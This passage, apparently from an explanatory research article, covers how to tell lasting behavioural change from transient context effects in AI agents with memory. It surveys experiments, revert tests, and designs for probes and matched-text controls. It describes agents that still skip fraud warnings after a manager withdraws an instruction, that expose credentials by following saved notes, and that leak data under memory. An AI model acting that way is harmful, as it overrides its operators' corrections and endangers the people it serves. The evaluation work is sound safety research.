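# Distinguishing lasting behavioral change from transient context effects in AI agents with memory

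## What does an AI agent with memory carry from one session to the next?

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to do things like send email, edit files, look up records and carry out tasks with many steps. Many agents also have memory. The software around the model saves records of past work and later adds some of them to the model's input, so that people don't have to repeat their preferences in each session. But memory can also allow an instruction to keep affecting what an agent does after the person who gave it has withdrawn it. An evaluator who notices this has to work out whether something has changed durably, and where.

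Suppose a small company's office agent works for two weeks under an instruction to act fast and skip caveats, and the manager then withdraws the instruction. The following Monday, a colleague forwards an odd-looking invoice. The agent approves it in two sentences without mentioning the changed bank details, which it would have flagged a month earlier. Tallam (2026) tested a similar case in a small experiment in *Layered Mutability*. He rewrote an agent's description of itself to favor concise, decisive answers with few caveats, let the agent collect memories of users who rewarded speed and confidence, and then restored the original description.

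### A model call keeps nothing

The model at the agent's center cannot form a habit between calls, even if the agent appears to have one. OpenAI's developer documentation describes each text generation request as independent and stateless. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the same default, in which the developer sends the full conversation history with every request. The developer can even write the model's earlier replies by hand. The text that a model receives during one conversation or task is its session context, which is lost when the session ends unless other software has saved it.

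OpenAI and Anthropic can both store conversations for developers. OpenAI can save a conversation as an object with its own identifier, usable across sessions and devices. Anthropic has a trial feature that keeps a thread until five minutes after its last request. These services change where the text is stored between calls, but the model still has to receive it again each time, and OpenAI bills all the earlier text in a chain of calls as input.

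On that Monday, the office agent's answer came from the model's weights, which are the numbers fixed by training, and the session context. If the weights are the same as a month ago, any difference in the answer comes from either a change in the text the model receives or chance. Tallam points out that if someone restores the original instructions and empties the memory, the request is byte for byte the one the agent would have received before anything happened.

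### Writing, retrieving, responding

Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, sets out the cycle in two equations:

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

xₜ is the new input, such as the forwarded invoice, and Mₜ is the memory store, which holds records outside the model between sessions. R is the retrieval step, which selects records from the store and puts them into the session context. The model π produces an action aₜ from the input, the retrieved records and its current goals gₜ. U then updates the store using the input, the action, what the environment returned (oₜ) and any reward or rating (rₜ).

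According to *Memory in the LLM Era* (2026), a memory system usually saves selectively, extracting preferences, facts and notable events from an interaction and storing them as entries. Du adds that a well-designed update also summarizes, removes duplicates, settles contradictions and sometimes deletes entries. Three corrections of a date format in January and February can become one record that the user prefers day before month. For the office agent, a fortnight of requests for shorter replies could be saved as "the manager wants decisive answers without caveats", which doesn't mark the preference as temporary.

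When the next input arrives, the software retrieves stored records, commonly by ranking them by similarity to the input and taking the top few. How it presents them to the agent varies. In the set-up of *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026), one mode appends past task records to the agent's standing prompt with a note to use them as evidence. Other modes first have a model distill the records into advice, which is added under a heading such as "Behavioral Patterns" or "Avoidance Rules" with a note to treat it as guidance. The office agent can therefore receive the same fortnight of records either as a set of precedents or as something close to an order.

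Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* that when a new task closely resembles the task in a retrieved record, the agent's output tends to resemble the recorded output. *mini-psych-agent* (2026) tested agents on psychological tasks, including a two-step choice game. After a rewarded round, DeepSeek agents under all four memory designs and GPT agents under three of them repeated their first choice at least 81 percent of the time, even when the goal had been reversed. Human participants did so 25 percent of the time.

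Yet an agent can also fail to act on a record it can access. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) gives the example of an agent that can report a user's pollen allergy when asked but ignores it when planning a spring outing. *Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses similar lapses within long tasks by adding a separate memory agent, which updates a bank of notes at intervals and then either inserts a short reminder or inserts nothing. With this addition, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on a benchmark of command-line tasks rose from 37.6 to 45.9 percent, and selective reminders worked better than inserting something every time. An evaluator therefore cannot infer an agent's behavior from its stored notes, since the agent may not act on a worrying note, and a change in when notes appear may alter its behavior even if the notes stay the same.

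The agent's curt approval of the invoice may also become a record, and next week the agent may retrieve it as a precedent. This cycle can then continue without the original instruction.

### Where a change can persist

The memory store is one of four places where something can persist from one session to the next. The table lists them and who can alter each. The operator is the organization that deploys the agent, and the provider is the company that trains and serves the model.

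| Place | In the office example | Agent | Operator | Provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions, loaded in every session | "Act fast, skip caveats" | Only if the software lets it edit them | Writes and withdraws them | Can add its own in products it runs |
| Memory store | A note that the manager dislikes caveats | Writes and often deletes records | Can usually switch it off; rights to read and edit vary | Designs and hosts it in its own products |
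| Files and other traces in the environment | An email template without its warnings | Yes, through its tools | Yes | Only where it hosts the workspace |
| Model weights | A trained tendency toward brevity | Only in systems that train on their own output | By fine-tuning, where available | Yes |

Tallam ranks the places where a change can persist by how easily people can inspect and undo it. Standing instructions are the easiest, since anyone can compare two versions and restore the old one. Memory is harder because a reviewer can read what the agent stored without knowing how strongly it will affect later decisions. Weights are the hardest. The ranking is a matter of judgment, and Tallam calls the accompanying scores heuristic, but the order seems right.

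Tallam's scheme has a real gap, however, because it has no separate layer for the environment. If the office agent removed warnings from a shared payment template during its fast fortnight, emptying its memory will not restore them, and the agent will follow the altered template when it opens it next month. Environment and memory also overlap. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists files and connected apps such as Gmail among the sources memory can draw on, so an email the agent wrote during that fortnight can return as context months later.

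The model's weights change more slowly. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models if the user has left that setting on, but by default it does not train on data from business workspaces. A provider can also update the model for reasons unrelated to the office agent, which would change the agent's behavior even if its memory stayed the same. Some research systems also store memory in forms that contain no readable text. The survey *Learning to Remember* (2026) covers memory in cached internal computations and add-on modules, as well as in external stores.

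### Memory designs and the products that use them

The simplest design puts the full history into every session. This works until the history outgrows the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can handle in one request. A recent-only buffer avoids the problem by keeping only the last few exchanges, so the office agent would lose its records of the fast fortnight once enough newer work had piled up. Similarity search keeps everything in an outside store and can retrieve a record of any age. With this design, the records from the fortnight may seem to be gone for weeks, until an invoice arrives that looks like one from that period.

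Summaries compress the history instead. Du warns that each pass drops rare details, so an instruction given once, such as never to touch the production database, may be gone after a week of rolling summaries. By the same logic, the office agent's summary could easily keep the preference for speed, which came up daily for two weeks, and lose its withdrawal, which came up once.

The choice of memory design can affect how often an agent replies unsafely. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight designs in simulated office assistants and counted unsafe replies that could be traced to retrieved memory. On test inputs selected as likely to cause trouble, the rate of these replies rose to between 0.3 and 0.5 for designs that searched broadly over a long history. It mostly stayed between 0.1 and 0.2 for the buffer that kept only recent history.

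The remaining design, common in coding and desktop agents, stores memory in plain files. Each Claude Code session, as Anthropic describes it, begins with a fresh context and then loads instruction files written by people and notes the agent has written for itself from corrections and preferences. If an operator removes an instruction from the instruction files, traces of it may remain in the agent's notes. OpenClaw, an agent that runs in a user's own computing environment, stores its memory as Markdown text files, and OpenClaw's *Memory overview* states that "there is no hidden state". When a new session starts, OpenClaw automatically loads its long-term file but only today's and yesterday's daily notes, so how long a lesson affects the agent depends largely on where the agent records it.

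Consumer products mix designs and are harder to inspect. ChatGPT's memory began in 2024 as a list of saved notes. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, from June 2026, describes the list's successor, a background process that synthesizes a memory state from many conversations and revises it over time. Users can read a summary of that state, but OpenAI cautions that the summary may omit things and that the sources displayed under a reply may not include everything that shaped it. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude saves short topics during a conversation and can also search past chats.

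An evaluator cannot clear Claude's memory entries or ChatGPT's saved memories by deleting the conversations they came from. When the owner of a business account turns Claude's memory off, the existing entries remain and become usable again if the owner turns it back on. The owner also cannot view or edit an individual member's memories.

### The four phases of a test

To find out what happened to the office agent, an evaluator needs to measure its behavior before, during and after the intervention. In the baseline phase, the agent works under its normal instructions. In the intervention phase, it receives the instruction, feedback or experience whose after-effects the evaluator is studying, here the order to act fast. The intervention ends at removal, when the manager withdraws the visible instruction. In the follow-up phase, ordinary work resumes and the evaluator measures again at intervals.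 The residue is any difference from baseline behavior that remains after removal. It may come from a stored lesson or from the way the system retrieves text, or it may have no durable cause.

The measurements have to come from probes, which are fixed test tasks given in the same form at every stage, with results that the system does not write to memory. Tallam used ambiguous workplace decisions, including a suspicious payment and a contract awaiting approval. Ordinary work is unsuitable because it changes over time. Al-Tawaha and colleagues showed this with 1,867 emails from one Enron mailbox, covering the months before the company collapsed. Unsafe replies accumulated for agents both with and without memory, since the mail was growing more sensitive. Probe results have to stay out of memory because an agent that stores its answer to the suspicious-payment probe has a precedent the next time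 it meets that probe.

The evaluator probes a snapshot, a frozen copy of the memory store, so that no number of probes will change it. Al-Tawaha and colleagues rebuilt the memory at every 200th interaction by resetting the agent and replaying its history up to that point, then ran 40 probes in read-only mode. They paired each probe with a run in which the same model answered without retrieving any memories.

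A temporary chat in ChatGPT is close to a read-only probe, because it can use existing memories but does not create or update any. An unpersonalized temporary chat is close to a no-memory run. A Claude chat with memory switched off is less isolated, because it stays in the history and later chats can find it by search.

### Why repeated runs differ

The same snapshot will usually give two different replies to the same probe. A language model computes probabilities for the next fragment of text, the software draws one at random, and an early difference in the draw can change the rest of the reply. Some interfaces let the caller fix the random seed. Tallam expects a repeated, seeded call to OpenAI to show no difference, and a repeated call to Anthropic to show a little sampling noise. Evaluators call the difference between repeated runs under identical conditions the noise floor, and a residue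 smaller than that does not show that the agent has changed.

Memory adds a second source of variation, which is easier to overlook. When a model writes the memory, what gets stored also varies randomly. Two copies of the office agent could have identical experiences for two weeks and end up with different notes, one holding a general rule against caveats and the other only a remark about a single email. In Tallam's first experiment, the agent's software chose which interactions to store, so the memory could have turned out otherwise. A follow-up pilot removed that variation by supplying the same fifty prepared items every time. The order of events can matter too. When Al-Tawaha and colleagues shuffled the history completely, the effect of memory dropped substantially for a design that arranges its records in a tree, while several other designs still showed a strong rise.

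An evaluator therefore has to repeat the test at two levels. Repeating probes on one snapshot shows how much the answers vary given what the agent stored. Only repeating the whole fortnight from a clean start shows how reliably the agent stores the instruction, because a hundred probes after one fortnight still test a single instance of storage.

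## What would count as a lasting change, and why does a before-and-after comparison not show it?

The office agent's curt approval on Monday was a single reply, and the same memory might have produced a careful one on another draw. Its behavior is the whole range of replies it could give, with their probabilities. Tallam writes an agent's action as a draw from probabilities that depend on the task and the agent's full state. Al-Tawaha and colleagues write a reply as a draw that depends on the input and the retrieved records. If the other text that the model receives has its own symbols, the expression becomes

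P(y | q, s, c, r)

This is the probability of reply y given the probe q, the standing instructions s, the retrieved records r, and the rest of the session context c, such as earlier turns of the conversation. As in Du's first equation, r = R(M, q), where M is the memory store. The expression assumes the model's weights stay the same.

To compare two such distributions, an evaluator has to choose a measure. For the odd-looking invoice, it could be the share of replies that mention the changed bank details. The evaluator will miss any change this measure does not capture. For example, the agent could mention the bank details as often as before but have become ruder to suppliers.

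### Four outcomes, each a comparison of runs

Suppose, using invented numbers, that at baseline the agent mentions the changed details in 80 percent of its replies. The manager then gives the order to act fast and withdraws it two weeks later. The share is now 30 percent in a conversation still open from those two weeks and 45 percent in a fresh session. The evaluator then replaces the records retrieved in the fresh session that came from the order with text of the same length and style that carries no lesson about speed or caveats, and the share rises to 70 percent. By comparing these shares, the evaluator can divide the total drop of 50 points into parts.

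| Outcome | Runs to compare | What differs | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leftover session context | The open conversation and a fresh session, with the same snapshot | Earlier turns of the conversation | 15 points |
| Stored change | A fresh session with the retrieved records, and one with matched text in place of the lesson | What the records state | 25 points |
| Retrieval artifact | A fresh session with the matched text, and one with the records retrieved at baseline | Which other records appear, and the amount and style of the text | 10 points |
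| No durable change | Both pairs of fresh sessions | As above | Both differences would be within the noise floor |

In symbols, let F be the share of replies that mention the changed details under the normal standing instructions. Let c₁ be the earlier turns of the open conversation and ∅ an empty one. Let r₀ be the records retrieved at baseline, r₁ those retrieved after removal, and r₁* the same records with matched text in place of the lesson. Then

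F(c₁, r₁) − F(∅, r₀) = [F(c₁, r₁) − F(∅, r₁)] + [F(∅, r₁) − F(∅, r₁*)] + [F(∅, r₁*) − F(∅, r₀)]

or −50 = −15 − 25 − 10. The sum always works, but the parts can depend on the order of the steps if the lesson has more force in an open conversation than in a fresh one. The evaluator also has to keep the agent's files and tools the same across the runs. Otherwise an altered payment template could reach the session context through the agent's tools and look like an effect of memory.

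A finding of no durable change requires both fresh-session differences to be small, because they can cancel each other out. A stored lesson might cut warnings by 20 points while retrieving older, more cautious records raises them by 20. The total change would be zero, but deleting the older records would reveal the lesson's effect. One pair of replies can't establish any of these outcomes, because replies also vary for reasons unrelated to memory. For this reason, *ConMem* (2026), which compares replies generated with and without a memory, counts the memory's effect as neutral if the reply did not substantively use it.

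The word "artifact" describes the cause of a behavior, and the behavior can still be harmful. An agent that overlooks changed bank details because its context is crowded will pay the wrong account. But the remedy is different, because deleting the manager's old preference would not help.

### Where to draw the line between storage and retrieval

It is tempting to separate stored changes from retrieval effects by asking which route an effect took. This doesn't work, because a stored record can affect a reply only if the agent retrieves it. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Causal Memory Policy*, express this as a product:

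effect of a record = probability of retrieving it × effect once retrieved

A record's effect once retrieved is the difference in the agent's behavior between a context that contains the record and a context of the same size with another record in its place. Every stored change is therefore also an effect of retrieval. If different text of the same length and style, in the same position, would have had the same effect, the lesson in the record isn't responsible for it.

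Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, made this kind of comparison using a memory about a houseplant. Six OpenAI and Anthropic models answered five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections in 3,000 trials, with the same ten search results available for each question. Just before the question, the software inserted either a short memory about the user or nothing. When the memory named a publisher the user liked, that publisher appeared among the first three citations 33 to 39 percentage points more often than with no memory. The memory "The user keeps a houseplant on their desk" had no detectable average effect on any of the five outcomes. The publisher memories still had an effect of 35 to 37 points when compared with the houseplant memory, so nearly all of their effect came from their content rather than from the presence of a memory.

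The results for single models were messier. The houseplant memory shifted Claude Opus 5.5's citations to the right by 0.133 on a scale of political balance, compared with only 0.073 for a memory that the user was a Republican. With six models and five outcomes, chance alone would produce one or two results that pass the usual 5 percent significance threshold, so this is weak evidence that the houseplant memory affected Opus's citations. Still, an evaluator who tested one model without a placebo could easily mistake a shift of that size for the effect of a lesson.

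A no-memory run is a poor substitute for a placebo because it removes helpful and harmful records together. In *What to Admit and How to Present* (2026), switching off an agent's memory reduced the rate of misled answers to zero, but it also reduced accuracy on a personalization task to 1 percent. A no-memory run can show that a behavior depends on memory, but not which record is responsible.

The amount of added text can also matter a lot. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six memory and retrieval systems an extra step that organizes facts by whether they are still valid. Accuracy rose by 32 to 67 points. Using a control matched for length and cost, they attributed only 15 to 32 of those points to organizing the facts, and the rest to added context.

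The evaluator has to judge how closely the replacement text should match the original. A memory about a houseplant controls for the presence of a memory, but not for its topic. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) uses a tighter control, pairing responses that differ in one proposition and are otherwise worded as similarly as possible. For the office agent, the evaluator could replace "the manager wants decisive answers without caveats" with "the manager wants decisive answers without attachments". If the agent still omits its warnings, the cause is probably the reference to the manager or to decisiveness.

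The matching rule has a weakness when the intervention is about style. Xiong and colleagues found that an agent's output tends to resemble the outputs in the records it retrieves, so two weeks of curt replies could make the office agent curt even if it never stored a rule. A replacement that keeps the curt style would preserve this effect, and the evaluator would classify the curtness as a retrieval artifact. The manager might reasonably object that curtness is what the agent learned from the order. The evaluator therefore has to specify the lesson before the test. "Leaves out warnings about changed bank details" works well, because a short reply can include such a warning.

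### A record that only a rare probe retrieves

Suppose the agent's only record of the order is attached to one Portuguese supplier, and the agent retrieves it only for that supplier's invoices. On every other probe the retrieval probability is zero, so the measured effect is also zero, even if the agent would react strongly to the record. Behnam and Wang prove that adding the record to the store or removing it cannot reveal what effect it would have once retrieved, so these probes cannot distinguish it from a useless record.

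Even a probe on the right topic can fail to retrieve the relevant record. Behnam and Wang studied records needed to answer particular questions in two tests of conversational memory. The retrieval system never returned 54 percent of these records in one test and 67 percent in the other. In the first test, retrieval was close to all or nothing. Of the 113 records, the system never returned 61, and it returned 37 others over 80 percent of the time.

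Averaging over probes also hides such records. If a note reduces warnings by 60 points but only one probe in thirty retrieves it, the average effect is 2 points, which may well be below the noise floor. Behnam and Wang found this ratio in one analysis, where 77 of 109 necessary records mattered for only one question in thirty. The estimated difference in usefulness between necessary and unnecessary records was 0.300 when they analyzed each question separately and 0.038 when they pooled the questions.

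*When Context Changes* (2026) draws on a distinction that the psychologists Tulving and Pearlstone made in 1966 between information that is available in memory and information that is accessible at a given moment. The Portuguese supplier's record is available throughout but accessible only for some invoices. It causes a stored change only on the probes that retrieve it, so a finding of no stored change applies only to the probes the evaluator used.

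### A note the agent reads back from a file

The definitions also apply to agents that keep notes in plain files, where opening the file is the retrieval step. The evaluator replaces the lesson in a copy of the file and leaves everything else unchanged.

*Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) did something close to this. When an agent's context was replaced and it had to rely on its saved files, the experiment split the run into three copies. One kept its memory files, one had blank files, and one had files of matched length from a different task in the same environment. Average success was 14.1 points lower with blank files and 11.5 points lower with the files from another task. The agent therefore depended mostly on what its notes contained. However, notes about the wrong task can mislead an agent as well as fail to help it, so the mismatched files are not a neutral placebo.

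The effect of a lesson saved in a file can also depend on the text around it. Al-Tawaha and colleagues describe an agent that writes a script to check a computer system's health and saves a note on the procedure. In a later session, it follows the note and exposes credentials. They ran 20 tests of this kind, keeping the agent's note the same and adding up to 20,000 tokens (short fragments of text) of harmless developer conversations to its memory. In all seven combinations of model and platform, the agent exposed credentials more often as they added more text.

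The behavior caused by the note is a stored change, while the increase caused by the added text is a retrieval artifact. The experiment does not fully explain the increase. Al-Tawaha and colleagues suggest that more text dilutes the agent's attention to safety, and that routine discussion of configurations makes access to credentials seem normal. Testing the agent with the same amount of text about cooking would help separate these explanations.

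### An effect that fades as newer records arrive

The office agent may return to normal after several months even if nobody deletes anything. With similarity search, each new record about invoices competes with the old one for a place in the session context. Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Meaning*, model the chance that a record survives this competition as

retention = exp(−μΛ)

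where Λ is the expected number of new records so far and μ is the chance that a new record is similar enough to compete. If μ is one in a thousand, retention falls to 37 percent after a thousand new records and to 5 percent after three thousand.

Their experiments support the idea that competition among records causes the forgetting. With 10,000 competing records, retention in a similarity-search system fell roughly as a power of time, with an exponent of 0.44, so a record ten times as old was a little over a third as likely to survive. With no competitors, the exponent was below 0.01. Keyword search showed no such forgetting, but it agreed with similarity search on only 15.5 percent of queries. An evaluator should therefore report how many records the agent has added since removal, as well as how many days have passed, because an agent that sits idle for three months may not have changed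 at all.

An old record's influence may fade because new records push it out of the retrieved set, which lowers its probability of retrieval, or because they appear beside it and outweigh it, which lowers its effect once retrieved. *Controlled Memory Interference in Continual LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes records that should guide a decision from neutral records and from competing records, which are relevant but wrong for the current situation. After removal, a note that the manager wants normal caution again should guide the office agent, and the old preference for speed competes with it.

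A model does not always use the newer note. Fan and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash all the evidence it needed to answer 306 questions, and it failed 36. Judges from two model families agreed that in 16 of those failures, the model had used an outdated or incomplete version of the facts. The count of 16 is probably an upper estimate, since human reviewers attributed fewer failures to that cause.

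If the old record is still in the store but is no longer retrieved, the stored change has ended for these probes with the current records. It could return if someone deletes the newer records or if a new invoice closely resembles one from the fast fortnight. An evaluator who counts a change as lasting if it could come back needs to test for that separately.

### Two agents with the same record

All of these definitions compare runs that differ in one specified way. A before-and-after comparison has no such control, because the tasks, the records and the people using the agent can all change between the two dates.

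Suppose two companies each use an agent to check 200 suspicious invoices before a busy fortnight and 200 after it. Some invoices are easy, with an obviously wrong account number, and others are hard. At first, both agents catch 95 percent of the easy ones and 45 percent of the hard ones. Agent A then stores a lesson that makes it less careful, and its rates fall to 75 and 25 percent. Agent B stores nothing important, but fraudsters begin sending its company harder invoices.

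| | Easy invoices caught | Hard invoices caught | Total caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents, before | 171 of 180 | 9 of 20 | 180 of 200 |
| Agent A, after | 135 of 180 | 5 of 20 | 140 of 200 |
| Agent B, after | 95 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 140 of 200 |

Both companies see the catch rate fall from 90 to 70 percent. More data of the same kind would not tell the two agents apart, because the totals could stay identical for years. Sorting the invoices by difficulty would, but only because the example has two known levels of difficulty. In practice, a company may not know what has made its invoices harder. Behnam and Wang identify the same problem inside memory systems, where the query affects both which records the agent retrieves and how well it performs. A record that the agent retrieves mainly for hard questions will seem to cause failures.

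### The Enron mailbox

The same problem arises in real correspondence. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran 1,867 Enron emails, dated from January 2000 to August 2001, in their original order through an agent with memory and one without. An automated judge counted replies that leaked private information, made unauthorized commitments or were unsafe in some other way. The cumulative count rose for both agents.

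The agent without memory could not have learned anything from earlier emails, so its count of violations must have risen because the emails were becoming more numerous and more sensitive. An evaluator who had plotted only the agent with memory could easily have mistaken the rise for a gradual corruption of its memory. A cumulative count is also a poor measure of change because it rises even when the rate of violations is constant. Only a steeper slope would suggest that the agent is getting worse, and a surge in email can produce that too.

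Al-Tawaha and colleagues made the same comparison on several streams of email, and the agent without memory consistently had fewer violations. This is better evidence that memory matters, because both versions handled the same messages. But the size of the gap doesn't show whether the memory is becoming more harmful. Suppose memory causes an unsafe reply to 5 percent of sensitive emails. If sensitive emails rise from 100 to 300 a month, the monthly gap grows from 5 violations to 15, although the effect of memory on each email is the same. The study therefore uses these comparisons as a check on realism and measures the effect of accumulated memory with fixed probes.

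The judge's errors can also widen the gap. Human reviewers checked 855 pairs of replies from the study's three datasets and found 112 false alarms among the replies written with memory and 35 among those written without it. Only two of these false alarms were in the 186 Enron pairs, both in replies written with memory, and the rest were in the two synthetic datasets. Judge errors are therefore unlikely to explain much of the Enron gap.

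### True and spurious state dependence

Economists have faced the same problem in studying unemployment. People who have been unemployed are more likely than others to be unemployed later, and Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, gives two explanations. Unemployment may change a person's skills, preferences or opportunities, so that an otherwise identical person who had kept their job would be less likely to be unemployed later. He calls this true state dependence. Or people may differ in lasting ways that the economist has not measured, and those differences cause both the earlier and the later unemployment. Earlier unemployment then predicts later unemployment without affecting it, which he calls spurious state dependence.

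Heckman illustrates the distinction with urns of red and black balls. Drawing a red ball means the event occurs. For the office agent, the event could be a curt approval.

| Urn | What changes it | Counterpart in agents |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has the same urn and returns each ball | Nothing | Random variation between runs of one unchanged agent |
| People have different urns and return each ball | Nothing | Agents with different standing instructions or kinds of work |
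| Everyone starts with the same urn, and each red draw adds red balls | The outcome of the draw | A curt approval becomes a record and later a precedent |
| Everyone starts with the same urn, and someone randomly replaces some of the balls after each draw | Something unrelated to the outcome | A changing stream of tasks, or an update to the model |

Only the urn that gains red balls after a red draw has true state dependence. The urn with random replacements is the most likely to mislead an evaluator, because its past draws predict later ones, though less strongly as time passes. A slow change in the kind of invoices a company receives could produce the same pattern as a memory that newer records are crowding out. The Enron agent without memory is like this urn, since its violations changed with the mail and not with its own earlier replies.

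Heckman's data show how large the error can be. He used three years of survey data to study whether recent work made married women aged 45 to 59 more likely to work again. Roughly 80 percent of them had worked either in every year or in none. A model that ignored unmeasured differences between the women gave recent work a coefficient of 1.46, while a model that allowed for those differences gave 0.136. The version Heckman preferred gave nearly twice 0.136, which means the first model overstated the coefficient about fivefold. Even in that version, the evidence for any effect of recent work was modest.

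An evaluator who pools logs from many agents can make the same mistake. If the agents that gave curt replies in March also gave them in April, they may have learned from their own replies, or they may work in departments that prefer short emails. Heckman's remedy is to follow individuals over time and give each one its own baseline. This would account for fixed differences between departments, but not for tasks that change from month to month.

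An evaluator can copy an agent, order one copy to act fast, and give both copies the same tasks. If their behavior differs by more than the noise floor after the evaluator removes the order, the order caused the difference. This comparison tests directly for true state dependence. Heckman could not run it in labor economics because he could not copy a woman's life and rerun it without the job. The test requires many pairs of copies because what an agent stores varies between runs.

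True state dependence is broader than stored change. It also covers a retrieval artifact that the order caused, leftover session context and an altered payment template, since none of these would exist in the copy that never received the order. Identifying a stored lesson therefore still requires the matched-text comparison. True state dependence can also be temporary, so claiming it is weaker than claiming a unit root, the property of a time series in which shocks have permanent effects.

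The order may also change the tasks. A colleague who receives a curt answer may ask more follow-up questions, or stop sending difficult invoices. The effects of harder work should be attributed to the order only if the agent's own replies caused that work to arrive. *When Errors Become Memories* separates the effect of a changed memory from that of a changed conversation by feeding a correct or an erroneous response into the agent's memory and, independently, into the system that generates the user's next question, which gives four combinations to compare. An evaluator who gives both copies of the office agent the same list of tasks excludes the order's effect on later questions. Letting colleagues respond freely to each copy includes that effect, but the two agents then no longer face the same work.

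## What have experiments found when an instruction is removed but the memory stays?

In Tallam's first experiment, restoring an agent's original description of itself while leaving its memory in place brought its behavior only about a third of the way back to normal on the main measure. A follow-up pilot with two other models produced higher ratios but is weaker evidence of a stored change.

### The revert experiment

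The agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini, and a larger model, GPT-4.1, scored its replies. The original description told the agent to be "careful, thorough, and uncertainty-aware". The edited one told it to take the shortest path to a useful recommendation and minimize caveats. To build up memory, Tallam repeatedly sent the agent five requests that a hurried manager might make. One was to remember that speed and momentum mattered more to the team than a complete first response, and another was to compress any uncertainty and lead with what to do.

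Tallam compared four versions of the agent on five tasks: an urgent security patch, an odd payment request below the limit for manual review, a possible data breach, a contract with one vague clause, and a barely tested software fix. GPT-4.1 scored each reply from 1 to 7 on five scales. Trait strength measures how well a reply fits the edited description, and the last column measures how well it fits whichever description the agent currently has.

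| Condition | Description | Memory | Action bias | Thoroughness | Uncertainty awareness | Trait strength | Fit with current description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Original | None | 3.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edit only | Edited | None | 6.0 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edit and memory | Edited | Yes | 6.4 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Reverted | Original | Yes | 5.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.6 |

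The hysteresis ratio is the residue after removal divided by the change measured while the intervention was active. For trait strength, the active change was 7.0 − 2.0 = 5.0 points and the residue was 5.4 − 2.0 = 3.4 points, so

hysteresis ratio = 3.4 / 5.0 = 0.68

A ratio of 0 means the agent returned to baseline, and a ratio of 1 means the revert had no effect. Tallam reports the ratio only for trait strength, but the same calculation gives 0.65 for action bias and 0.94 for both thoroughness and uncertainty awareness. An evaluator who cared most about missing warnings would conclude that the revert had barely worked.

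### What the 0.68 leaves open

The edit alone raised trait strength to 7.0, the top of the scale, so this measure cannot show what memory added while the edited description was in place. If the replies became more decisive than the scale could register, the true active change was larger than 5.0 points and the ratio of 0.68 is too high.

A more serious problem is that the intervention had two parts and Tallam reversed only one. Tallam restored the original description, but nobody told the agent that the team no longer wanted speed, so the reverted agent may have been following a stored request that still stood. To test whether the edited description had a lasting effect, Tallam would have needed another agent that received the same five requests under the original description throughout. If that agent also scored 5.4, the edit would have had no lasting effect of its own.

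If the evaluator treats the stored requests as part of the intervention, a stored change is the most likely explanation. Tallam's experiment had no matched text to test whether the mere presence of a memory had an effect. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used such a control in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*. They gave eight models memories of a user's personal habits, such as hating to wait, before professional tasks where those habits were irrelevant. In scenarios chosen to provoke errors, the models shifted 38 to 83 percent of the critical settings toward worse values, compared with 5 to 12 percent when the memories were neutral but similar in length and format. It is therefore plausible that the content of Tallam's stored requests caused most of the residual effect.

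The scoring also has a weakness, because GPT-4.1 saw the agent's current description along with each reply. The control and reverted agents had the same description, so their scores are comparable. The agent with both the edit and memory had a different description, so its score, which determines the ratio's denominator, may not be comparable with theirs.

The sample is also small. Every average in the table is a multiple of 0.2, which is what five whole-number scores would give, so Tallam probably scored one reply per task. A one-point change on a single task in the reverted condition would move the ratio by 0.04. But if all five reverted replies had scored a point lower on trait strength, the ratio would still be 0.48. The experiment is reasonable evidence that this agent stayed more decisive than the control, but it doesn't reliably show how much more.

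### The two-model pilot

The follow-up pilot tested GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 on ten new tasks in each of the four conditions, with three random seeds, for a total of 240 replies. The tasks, such as deciding when to replace an employee's credentials after a lost laptop, again had several defensible answers. Tallam shortened both descriptions to two sentences, so the pilot's numbers are not directly comparable with the first experiment's.

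Tallam measured how far each reply was from the control reply to the same task with the same seed, rather than using a judge, and called this distance "drift". One measure was the edit distance (the smallest number of character changes that turns one text into the other) divided by the length of the longer text. The other used an embedding model, which converts texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers.

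| Model | Measure | Control | Edit only | Edit and memory | Reverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Embedding drift | 0 | 0.153 | 0.196 | 0.149 |
| GPT-4o mini | Edit distance | 0 | 0.774 | 0.829 | 0.759 |
| GPT-4o mini | Average length in characters | 1,580 | 508 | 318 | 575 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Embedding drift | 0 | 0.130 | 0.184 | 0.145 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Edit distance | 0 | 0.732 | 0.754 | 0.717 |
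| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Average length in characters | 1,726 | 1,530 | 818 | 1,143 |

For each task and seed, Tallam divided drift in the reverted condition by drift in the condition with both the edit and memory, then averaged the 30 results for each model. When drift was measured with embeddings, the average ratios were 0.784 for GPT-4o mini and 0.796 for Claude Haiku 4.5. With edit distance, they were 0.917 and 0.954. Two days before the run, Tallam had decided to go ahead with a larger study only if the 95 percent confidence interval lay entirely above 0.30 for both models on at least one measure. Both models met this threshold on both measures.

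### Why the pilot's ratios do not show a stored change

The pilot's memory consisted of 50 short questions and answers about software and infrastructure, which Tallam wrote in advance, and contained nothing the agent had experienced. In the reverted condition, a model received the original description, these 50 items and the task. A model with the same items would have received exactly the same text if its description had never been edited. Because a model keeps nothing between calls, the earlier edit could not have affected the reverted replies.

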